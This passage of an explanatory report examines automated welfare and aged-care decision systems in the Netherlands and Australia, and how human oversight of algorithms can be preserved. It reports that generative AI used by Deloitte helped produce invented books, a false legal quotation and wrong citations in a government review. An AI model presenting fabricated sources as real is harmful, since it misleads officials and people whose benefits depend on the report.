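The benefits office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with complaints and objections. It abandoned the model permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. The office had also relaxed its application of the all-or-nothing rule, and a 2020 law allowed it to make exceptions in cases of hardship.

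Its planned replacement was much simpler. It used fixed signs of a possible mistake, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, and did not learn from old decisions. The reviewer would know why a file had been selected and would tell the applicant. In 2021 the office tried this on 500 applications for rent benefit. A reviewer can check a rent that keeps changing by asking about it, which is far easier than checking a score built from dozens of indicators.

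Other parts of the tax authority have been slower to fix their systems. In March 2025 the government published a critical report by KPMG on the authority's Risk Analysis Model (RAM), a separate system, and conceded that the authority had not followed the rules on privacy, security and record-keeping when using it. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, followed up with *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (2025), which also covers similar systems. In May 2026, NL Times (2026) reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

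The government had also promised to report every year on how it was carrying out the 2024 inquiry's recommendations. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee had to remind it of that promise, according to an internal note from the Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*.

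## Australia's automated welfare penalties and the flawed review of them

While the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, another automated system was unlawfully cutting off Australians' unemployment payments. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises people who don't do what the government requires in return for benefits. Unlike the Dutch model, it runs on fixed rules that its owner, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), can in principle read line by line. But DEWR could not say whether those rules matched the law. It paid consultants to find out, and their report cited books that do not exist.

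### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

People on unemployment benefits must agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. A contractor called an employment services provider sets these tasks for most of them. If someone misses a task, the system can suspend their payment, and they also get a demerit point if they have no valid reason.

After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to see whether they can manage the tasks. After five, Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, makes its own assessment. If it decides they can manage, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. The third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Three months without a failure clears the record.

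Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) reports that about 195,000 people, roughly 30% of those with obligations, had their payments suspended in the last quarter of 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) puts the usual payment at A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, so people had little to fall back on when their payments stopped.

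In the Penalty Zone, an officer at Services Australia decides whether a person had a reasonable excuse for a failure. When the officer recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the software automatically cancelled their payment.

### One word in the law

Until April 2022, the law stated that the government "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if they had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the officer also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example, might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose their income.

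Nobody changed the software. Officers kept recording whether there was an excuse, and the system kept cancelling payments before anyone had considered the new question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments by July 2024.

DEWR had prepared the amendment itself. Its policy team knew that cancellations were automatic and assumed the legal team knew too. The legal team assumed the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Both thought the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet and discuss it. DEWR replied that no processes would change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

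These people knew enough between them to see the problem, but they never combined what they knew. Routine checks also missed it. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions followed the rules, but assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested whether the software followed the business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it also compared the software with the Act.

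Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023, while they were advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted soon after it received the draft, and concluded that it had left job seekers to bear the risk. DEWR's first failure was a lack of understanding, but in the months after the draft it continued despite a clear warning, as Human Services had with Robodebt.

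### Tracing the code to the law

By then DEWR had other reasons to doubt its system. It had disclosed three incidents in which the software wrongly penalised people or moved them towards a penalty.

| Date in Deloitte's review | What went wrong | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Two errors, present since 2018, imposed demerits, suspensions and cancellations without justification | 1,165 |
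| February 2024 | The repair of those errors introduced a new one, which imposed more wrong penalties | 73 |
| May 2024 | The system moved people towards penalties even though their fifth demerit had been removed and their assessment was still pending | 88 |

The Ombudsman reports that in April 2020 DEWR's IT team identified an error affecting the 1,165 people, but Deloitte says the first two errors went undetected until 2023. If both are right, the IT team's discovery never reached the people who could act on it.

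In December 2024 DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system. The main question, according to DEWR's *Statement from the Secretary in response to the independent assurance review*, was whether someone could clearly trace the coded rules back to law and policy. For the cancellation rule, the chain would run from a section of the Act to a policy on when to cancel, then to a business rule, then to lines of code. When Parliament changed "must" to "may", a lawyer could have used the chain to find the code that no longer matched the law. An auditor could trace a line of code back to the legal power behind it.

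Deloitte found that DEWR had no complete map of this kind. The designers had built the system around a central set of rules, but programmers had often bypassed those rules by writing quick fixes directly into the code. These fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicated, contradictory or needlessly complicated code. Any change meant searching several databases by hand and carried a high risk of breaking something else, as the February 2024 incident showed. Deloitte partly blamed the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget.

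In the other two incidents, the designers had misinterpreted the policy in 2018, and the code worked as they intended. Deloitte remarked that this made the software look more reliable but its decisions less reliable. It also found no sign that the system had ever let anyone exercise discretion, and it could not provide assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

So DEWR had partly lost track of its rules, but it had also never got them entirely right. The quick fixes made the design harder to follow, but skills that staff lost after 2018 can't explain errors that date from that year.

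### Invented books and a made-up quotation

DEWR published the review on 14 August 2025. Eight days later, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review told the department that Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had found serious errors in it.

The letters that DEWR later released show the citation errors he had noticed. The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt debts.

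Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. In a draft press statement, which DEWR also released, it wrote that "the content of each article referenced is accurate." Five days later the journalist wrote again. The report attributed two sentences to the judge in the Amato case, the court challenge that ended Robodebt, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders. The orders contain neither the sentences nor those paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

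The made-up quotation said, in effect, that the government needs evidence before it reduces someone's benefits. This is close to what the court decided, so a reader who knew the outcome but not the text of the judgment would have had no reason to doubt the quotation.

With DEWR's agreement, Deloitte had used a language model hosted by the department to help analyse the system's code. But it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it told the Department of Finance in September that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR objected that nobody had told it this. Deloitte admitted that its staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI.

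DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, and Deloitte agreed. The instalment was A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 price given by the Australian Financial Review. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) also reports that a senator called for a full refund.

A review under Deloitte's chief risk officer produced a corrected version on 26 September, with new references, a rewritten account of the Amato case and a note on the use of AI to analyse code. A further corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026, according to the notice that accompanies DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

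### Why neither side caught the errors

In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but she did not say which ones. Formatting citations is a dull job at the end of a project, and a reviewer who thinks of it as typing will check the punctuation without checking that the cited books exist.

The replacement references suggest that the report's writers had not relied on the sources they cited. Readers take a footnote as a sign that the writer has read the source and relied on it, and a writer who had done so would have known what the source was and would hardly have needed to find another. The report had cited one of the invented books in six footnotes, with different page numbers, and Deloitte replaced all six with the same book chapter and no page numbers. It replaced the missing article on responsibility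 and behaviour in social security with one about the structure of the information commissioner's office.

DEWR also had a chance to catch the errors. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, an official sent Deloitte a list of nine broken footnote links and three problems with page numbers. An invented book cited without a link could easily pass this check.

After the journalist's questions, DEWR checked the references line by line and marked dozens for review. Deloitte had been reviewing whether software could be traced to the law, but its description of the framework cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the social security legislation, which do not exist. DEWR's check was also inconsistent. Deloitte had given the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in five footnotes, and DEWR's checkers marked three of them for review and two as accurate.

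The check did not cover the arithmetic. Deloitte's June statement divides the 195,000 suspensions in a quarter by four instead of three, giving a monthly average of 48,667. The correct average is about 65,000. The demerit figures contain the same error.

Rudge found the invented books because he knew the field, not because he had a better procedure. He noticed that he didn't recognize a book on Centrelink attributed to a colleague. DEWR and Deloitte may well have employed people who could have done the same, but evidently none of them read the footnotes to see whether the books were real.

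### Whether the findings stand

Deloitte maintains that the corrections change none of its findings or recommendations. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote to the firm that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis". But DEWR did not reject the review and is still acting on it.

The most important findings also have support outside Deloitte's review. DEWR itself had disclosed the three incidents. The Ombudsman mentioned the review as confirming his own findings, but he based his conclusion that the cancellations were unlawful on the wording of the Act and on what the two agencies told him.

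The findings about the code are harder to check than the references to books, because only people with access to DEWR's system can verify a claim about thousands of lines of duplicated code. Deloitte's evidence for that claim includes interviews that it keeps on file, and it used AI to help with the technical analysis. There is no sign that this analysis was wrong, but outsiders found errors in the part of the report they could check, so the absence of known errors in the rest is only weak evidence that it is sound.

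### Buying in an understanding of one's own system

DEWR hired Deloitte because it didn't understand its own software well enough, and that also made it hard for the department to judge Deloitte's findings. It could check the links in a draft, but checking the conclusions would have required much of the knowledge it lacked.

Deloitte also warned in its statement that it was not engaged to interpret the law, had mostly not verified the department's information independently, and was giving no formal opinion under Australian auditing standards. But checking whether a rule matches the law requires interpreting the law, which DEWR left to a separate legal review. The department had divided the question between people who knew the software and people who knew the law, much as it had in 2021, when its policy and legal teams each relied on the other.

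Outside help can still be worth buying. Outside lawyers spotted the unlawful cancellations after two agencies had missed them for more than a year, and a newcomer may question things that staff take for granted. AccComp, the accounting firm that lost its software, also needed consultants to trace its missing entries, but its accountants then relearned the work themselves. The equivalent for DEWR would be to employ people who can keep a map from law to code up to date, because a consultant's report describes the system only as it was when the consultants left.

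### Cancellations return

DEWR says it is now doing this work, testing and mapping every process that could affect a payment. It says it has agreed with Services Australia on who does what when the law changes, and that it trains its staff every year in making lawful decisions, including how to use discretion. In August 2026 its new head, Simon Duggan, promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume penalties only once he was satisfied that the system would operate within the law.

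Two penalties returned on 26 October 2026. The system can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and it can cancel a suspended payment if the person does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful remain on hold until early 2027, while DEWR adds human decisions where the law requires them. In October, the department began inviting people to claim compensation for wrongful cancellations, according to its status page.

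The cancellations that have returned could affect far more people than the ones still on hold. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 of them in a single year before the pause. If 1% were wrong, 800 people a year would lose their income by mistake. DEWR paused these cancellations in September 2024, but another 45 people still lost their payments afterwards because of what it described to Deloitte as errors in its internal processes. It has since added daily manual checks.

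Five welfare and legal organisations on DEWR's advisory group for the framework opposed the restart. They said the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its phone line for help with unfair penalties. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 is far lower, but it covers only one kind of cancellation over 27 months.

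The groups want the government to abolish the penalty framework, so better software would not satisfy them. But some of their objections concern safeguards that the government has promised. In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and privacy in automated employment services. It was still a draft more than four years later, when the cancellations resumed. Antipoverty Centre's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) also objects that the system can again cancel a payment without human oversight, and reports that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, would not say she was confident that the system was lawful.

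## Aged-care funding in Australia: assessors who cannot overrule the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much public money an older person in Australia gets for continuing help at home. The assessor who interviewed the person must accept the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. In the welfare-penalty system, the law required officers to use their discretion, but the software prevented it. In home care, neither the law nor the software allows any discretion over the level of funding.

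### From an interview to a funding level

The Support at Home scheme has eight levels of funding for ongoing care. When it began, they ranged from A$10,731 a year for level 1 to A$78,106 for level 8, according to Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a commercial guide. Someone at level 3 got A$7,731 a year less than someone at level 4, and the gap between levels 7 and 8 was almost A$20,000.

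The assessor records the person's answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires for things such as memory, mobility and depression, and she uses the ones that fit the case. An algorithm uses her entries to assign the person to one of the eight levels or to a separate home-support program, or classifies the person as ineligible for both. A second algorithm assigns each person in Support at Home a priority category.

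The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. According to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the algorithm has three layers. The first assesses what the person can do, the second how well existing help meets their needs, and the third "compounding factors", which make a case more complicated than others with similar abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations under the new Aged Care Act, spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third, which are formulas with weights estimated from past cases.

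So nobody can calculate a real person's level from the Rules alone. As an invented example, suppose a man's abilities and existing help give him 50 points, level 4 starts at 55, and failing memory counts as a compounding factor. If it adds 4 points, he stays at level 3 and gets A$21,966 a year. If it adds 8, he moves to level 4 and gets A$29,696. His family could not tell which result was right without knowing how many points failing memory adds and where level 4 starts.

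The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. But later that month, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### How assessors lost the override

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the form, which produced 22,002 assessments. The department had not yet decided whether a person would keep the final say over funding. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm that reviewed the trial data, mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the algorithm would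 work well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

By October 2025 the software had an override function, and officials were discussing when assessors could use it. Under the 1 November edition of the assessors' manual, assessors could use it only to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and not to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

The department told assessment organisations that this was a clarification. It was more candid in the answers it prepared for staff, where one expected question was how anyone would know that the algorithm was correct now that "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". In its answer, the department cited the 22,000 assessments, pointed out that assessors still used their judgement in filling in the form, and promised regular monitoring. Assessors who used the override function could still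 enter a reason, but the department planned to watch for uses that broke the new guidance and raise them with the organisations it paid to do the assessments.

The department gave a legal reason for the change. It said section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets the criteria for each level, does not allow anyone to approve a different level. The department withheld its legal advice from the released papers, but the Ombudsman also concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. Officials therefore seem to have been following the law, unlike in Robodebt, where the government acted unlawfully. However, the government had written the Rules and could have left room for exceptions.

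According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before assessors lost the power to override the algorithm. The hearing also heard that the algorithm had never been trialled before its introduction. The department's figure of 22,000 does not necessarily contradict this, because it comes from a 2023 trial that collected data for building the algorithm. The Ombudsman later noted that this trial had involved an earlier version of the tool.

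Opposition grew during 2026. In February, independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", according to *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026). A member of the government's aged care advisory panel also compared the system to Robodebt. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners called human oversight essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (Australian Human Rights Commission, 2026). *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (Inspector-General of Aged Care, 2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features that may undermine the scheme's aim of helping people stay at home.

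### What the Ombudsman found

In 2017 the Ombudsman's office received misleading assurances about Robodebt. On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports that he found that the public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result. The department had also not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions.

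The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because someone who has the equations can follow every step, but an assessor or client without them cannot. The official was discussing one of the Royal Commission's recommendations, so the department knew about that recommendation before the scheme began, yet it took almost another year to publish its description of the algorithm.

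The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people got the wrong level. The other evidence on accuracy is weak. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that hundreds of older people say the tool downgraded them, and that the minister insisted complaints were minimal. But a downgrade can be correct, and a frail person who receives an unexplained result may not complain.

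Aged Care Guide also gives figures that appear to be review outcomes. Reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or about 59% of those they ruled on. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% cannot be the error rate for all decisions, because people with a good case are more likely to request a review and persist with it. Some of the mistakes may also have been in what the assessor recorded, since the department allows corrections to an assessment.

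Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines the tests. They don't always compound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But near a cut-off, one wrong answer can cost a person thousands of dollars. The article's better point is that no studies show how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare.

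The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who formally approve each level, substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department merely noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report and table it in parliament in the first half of 2027.

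An opposition bill would go further by letting assessors vary the result, requiring notices to explain how the tool was used, and allowing anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). Aged Care Insite reported that the bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

### The government's case

The department's main argument is consistency. If assessors can change the funding level, two people with the same needs may get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor or a more persuasive relative. Dawes, Meehl and Faust concluded that experts overrule formulas too often, which gives this argument some support.

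The budget is also limited, and an assessor sees the needs of the person in front of her but not those of the people still waiting. If assessors moved five people from level 3 to level 4, the extra cost would be about A$38,650 a year, enough to support nearly two more people at level 3. The Ombudsman's proposed test would do little to contain such costs, because more care is in almost any frail person's best interests. Allowing overrides only when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate would be easier to defend.

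However, researchers had checked those formulas against actual outcomes, and nobody has published a similar check of this algorithm. Any error in it will also be applied consistently. If it gives too little weight to dementia, for example, everyone with dementia will get too little funding, and no assessor can make an exception.

The trial's 22,000 assessments provide a lot of data overall, but much less on some conditions. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the depression scale and the two incontinence scales. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tests. Few people took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance.

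The department has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. These should have helped with the rarer conditions, although they date from before the new Act took effect in November 2025. Even with more assessments, the department also cannot tell whether the algorithm assigned a person the right level unless someone compares that level with an independent judgement or with what later happened to the person.

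### Judgement that cannot change the result

An aged-care assessor may know exactly why a funding level is too low but have no power to raise it, whereas AccComp's accountants had the authority to correct their tax reports but no longer knew what was missing from them. Training would not give the assessor that power. A change in the Rules could restore her authority immediately, but this would help only if she still had the skill to use it.

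After ten years, an assessor who cannot influence the funding level might no longer be able to judge what it should be. She gets neither the practice nor the feedback that Bainbridge thought such skill needs, because she has little reason to work out the right level and never finds out whether her own choice would have been better. New assessors may never learn to make that judgement. The override was removed too recently for anyone to know whether this will happen.

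Assessors may keep some of their skill, because they still choose the tests, interpret the answers, draw up a support plan with the client, and decide when to recommend residential or end-of-life care. In April 2026 some complained that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, which suggests that they were still forming their own views.

Working conditions may do more damage than assessors' inability to overrule the algorithm. For *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, Egan (2026) interviewed two experienced assessors who had left because of corner-cutting, poor training and unrealistic workloads. Two people are not a representative sample, but the system was under pressure, with about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Rushed telephone assessments would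 also make the algorithm less accurate, because its only information about a client is what the assessor enters.

An assessor who disagrees with the algorithm might also be tempted to change its inputs. If she thinks a man needs level 4, she could record that he walks less steadily than he does. She would still be using her judgement, but nobody else could check it, and the false entry would hide her disagreement from the department. If the department used her false entries to update the algorithm, they could distort other people's results. An open override with a written reason would give the department a record of cases where the algorithm might be wrong.

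### Who takes responsibility for the decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that using the algorithm could wrong people even if the independent review finds it as accurate as the best assessors. Her argument concerns decisions that can change a life, especially where someone already has a duty to the person affected, as a doctor has to a patient. In her view, respecting that person as a moral equal requires someone to consider what the decision means for the person's life and to endorse the decision as their own. Software cannot do this, and an official who only reports its output does not do it. The person is therefore denied something they are owed, even if an expert would have reached the same answer.

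Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to apply a rule to a person in front of her must keep asking whether the rule is a good one. An assessor who has to tell a woman that she will get less help than she needs could question the rule in the same way.

Susienka says her concerns apply mainly to predictive and generative AI, and less to older systems that follow explicit rules. The aged-care algorithm has features of both. Its first two layers apply published criteria, but the third uses weights derived from data about other people. Her argument that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people like them, therefore applies most clearly to the third layer.

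The best reply is that the people who make a rule can take responsibility for it. Few people feel insulted when they qualify for a pension at a set age without an official assessing their life. Ministers chose the age, and voters can hold them to account. A fixed rule may also show more respect for people the assessor never meets, who would lose out if she were generous to the person she does meet. Susienka considers the idea that treating everyone alike is a form of equal respect, but replies that it still does not give anyone recognition as an individual. That loss seems small compared with getting too little care because an assessor was inconsistent.

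The reply is convincing for a pension age because anyone can read the rule and check a date of birth. It is weaker for aged-care funding, because ministers can hardly answer for a formula that the public cannot reproduce, and a person's need for care is much harder to establish than her age. But if the algorithm were public and had proved accurate, the argument for a fixed result would be strong, at least in ordinary cases.

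Susienka doubts that officials would often use an override, and she quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who have one can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. The delegates who approve aged-care funding have even less control, because they cannot change the level they approve. Even a rarely used override would be an improvement, because a delegate who could change the level would have to decide whether she agreed with it. The review route planned for January 2027 could do the same in exceptional cases, if the reviewer can set a different level.

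## Ways to keep people able to check the algorithm

Letting Australia's aged-care assessors override the algorithm would protect their clients only if the assessors could tell when to do so. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have proposed several ways to help people keep this ability, but few of the proposals are supported by much evidence from real workplaces.

### The duty to oversee in the EU's AI Act

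The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits or a loan. The European Commission's online guide to the law gives the current wording on its page *Article 14*. A supplier must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

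Knowing about automation bias does little to prevent it. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled even doctors who had just taken a course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough, because the bias also depends on a system's design and the conditions in which people use it. A supplier can improve the interface but has no control over conditions such as how many files an officer has to close in a day.

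The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the law that summer. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by then.

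The AI Act also does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging, though the Dutch risk model would probably have counted as high-risk AI.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies, raises a more basic objection. Green argues that the policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, while the evidence suggests that people are poor at this. Requiring oversight can then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame the person who was meant to catch the error. The manual step that the Australian government added to Robodebt in 2017 fits this description well.

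Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case. This seems better than assuming either that people can oversee a system or that they can't, because their ability depends partly on their experience, as the gap between veterans and beginners in the mammography experiment showed. But a test before adoption measures people who have been doing the work themselves, so the agency would have to repeat it every year or two to find out whether they can still oversee the algorithm.

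### Flying by hand

Airlines have long tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills, even though autopilots now do most of the flying. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, because constant use of the autopilot could leave them slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. Six months later an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the plane get too slow.

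The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines test manual flying in training and encourage it on ordinary flights, at least periodically for a whole departure or arrival. The captain should decide each time whether to fly by hand, based on the weather, the traffic, and the crew's fatigue and experience. The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless there is scientific evidence for them. This is sensible because a quota could push a tired crew to fly by hand in bad weather, but it also means that an airline can adopt the policy while its pilots fly by hand no more than before.

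For years after the first alert, the FAA did not check whether airlines had increased manual flying, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the transport department's Office of Inspector General. The FAA estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time. The audit also cites a 2010 study in which pilots flew without automation and needed 4 points out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard. They averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, the loops a plane flies while it waits to land.

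More recent evidence is patchy but not encouraging. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines, 30% of whom admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Some said that many airlines discourage or ban hand flying on passenger flights. Others said that pilots avoid it because flight-data monitoring software might flag them for imprecise flying. European airlines reported doing much better, though the consultant who ran the survey doubted some of their answers. EASA, the European regulator, updated its own advice in June 2025 in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but that advice is not mandatory either.

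Office managers may learn more from which skills pilots lose. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but many had trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots, some of whom had not flown for up to two years. Knowledge of how the autopilot and flight computer work seemed to fade more than other knowledge. Those who had stopped flying weren't using automation either, so the study can't isolate its effect, and each group had only eight people. Still, both studies suggest that an accountant who wants to stay in practice should work out for herself how to treat an asset, because typing the figures into a spreadsheet won't help much.

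Having office staff decide some cases without the algorithm need not add much work. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases a year and its staff decide 2% of them without the algorithm, taking two hours on each instead of 20 minutes. The extra work comes to about 333 hours a year, or a fifth of one full-time job. The agency should choose these cases at random, because staff who choose their own will probably take easy ones.

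### Judging before seeing the answer

Staff can also practise on every case by writing down their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Green is sceptical of oversight in general but accepts that this can help.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a theory of why the order should matter. Its example is safety engineering, where an engineer lists everything that could go wrong with a machine. An engineer who starts from an AI's list tends to think of hazards of the same kind. She spends most of her time checking the list, which leaves little for finding what is missing, and she doubts any hazard the AI didn't mention. Her manager, who has seen the AI produce a draft in minutes, may also give her less time.

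In the model, these four effects multiply. Suppose the engineer would find 70% of the hazards alone, and each effect leaves her with 80% of her ability. She would then find 0.8⁴ × 70%, or about 29%. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI what she has missed, the first two effects disappear and she finds 0.8² × 70%, or about 45%, before the AI adds anything. These numbers are invented, and Siddique relies on estimates and reports no experiment.

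Experiments give the idea moderate support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Overall, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who were just shown a recommendation with an explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

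*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, found that those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore seems to make people more attached to their own answers, which helps only if those answers are good. In the American trial of a customised GPT-4, clinicians who answered first also scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. But answering first did not take the veterinary radiologists any longer overall, so the procedure may take less time than managers fear.

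The records of doctors' first answers may be worth more than any immediate gain in accuracy. They measure how well doctors perform unassisted, which AccComp never had a measurement of. If a hospital compares these answers with what turned out to be wrong with the patients, it can detect within months that its doctors are getting worse, without switching off the AI. But the doctors have to try, and someone in a hurry can type in any answer to see the AI's.

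### Planting errors

An institution can measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting some for them to find. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether she spotted it.

The invented agency from the beginning could do the same. Its reviewers made 300 corrections a year, and the managers couldn't tell whether good reviewers were checking a good tool or poor reviewers a bad one. Suppose they hide 100 wrong decisions among the year's 10,000 files, and the reviewers catch 60. If p is the share caught and n the number planted, the 95% interval is roughly

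p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.60 ± 0.10

so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Dividing the 300 genuine corrections by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many errors the tool made.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Errors the tool made | Errors that reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 430 to 600 | 130 to 300 |
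| 20 of 100 | 12% to 28% | 1,100 to 2,500 | 800 to 2,200 |

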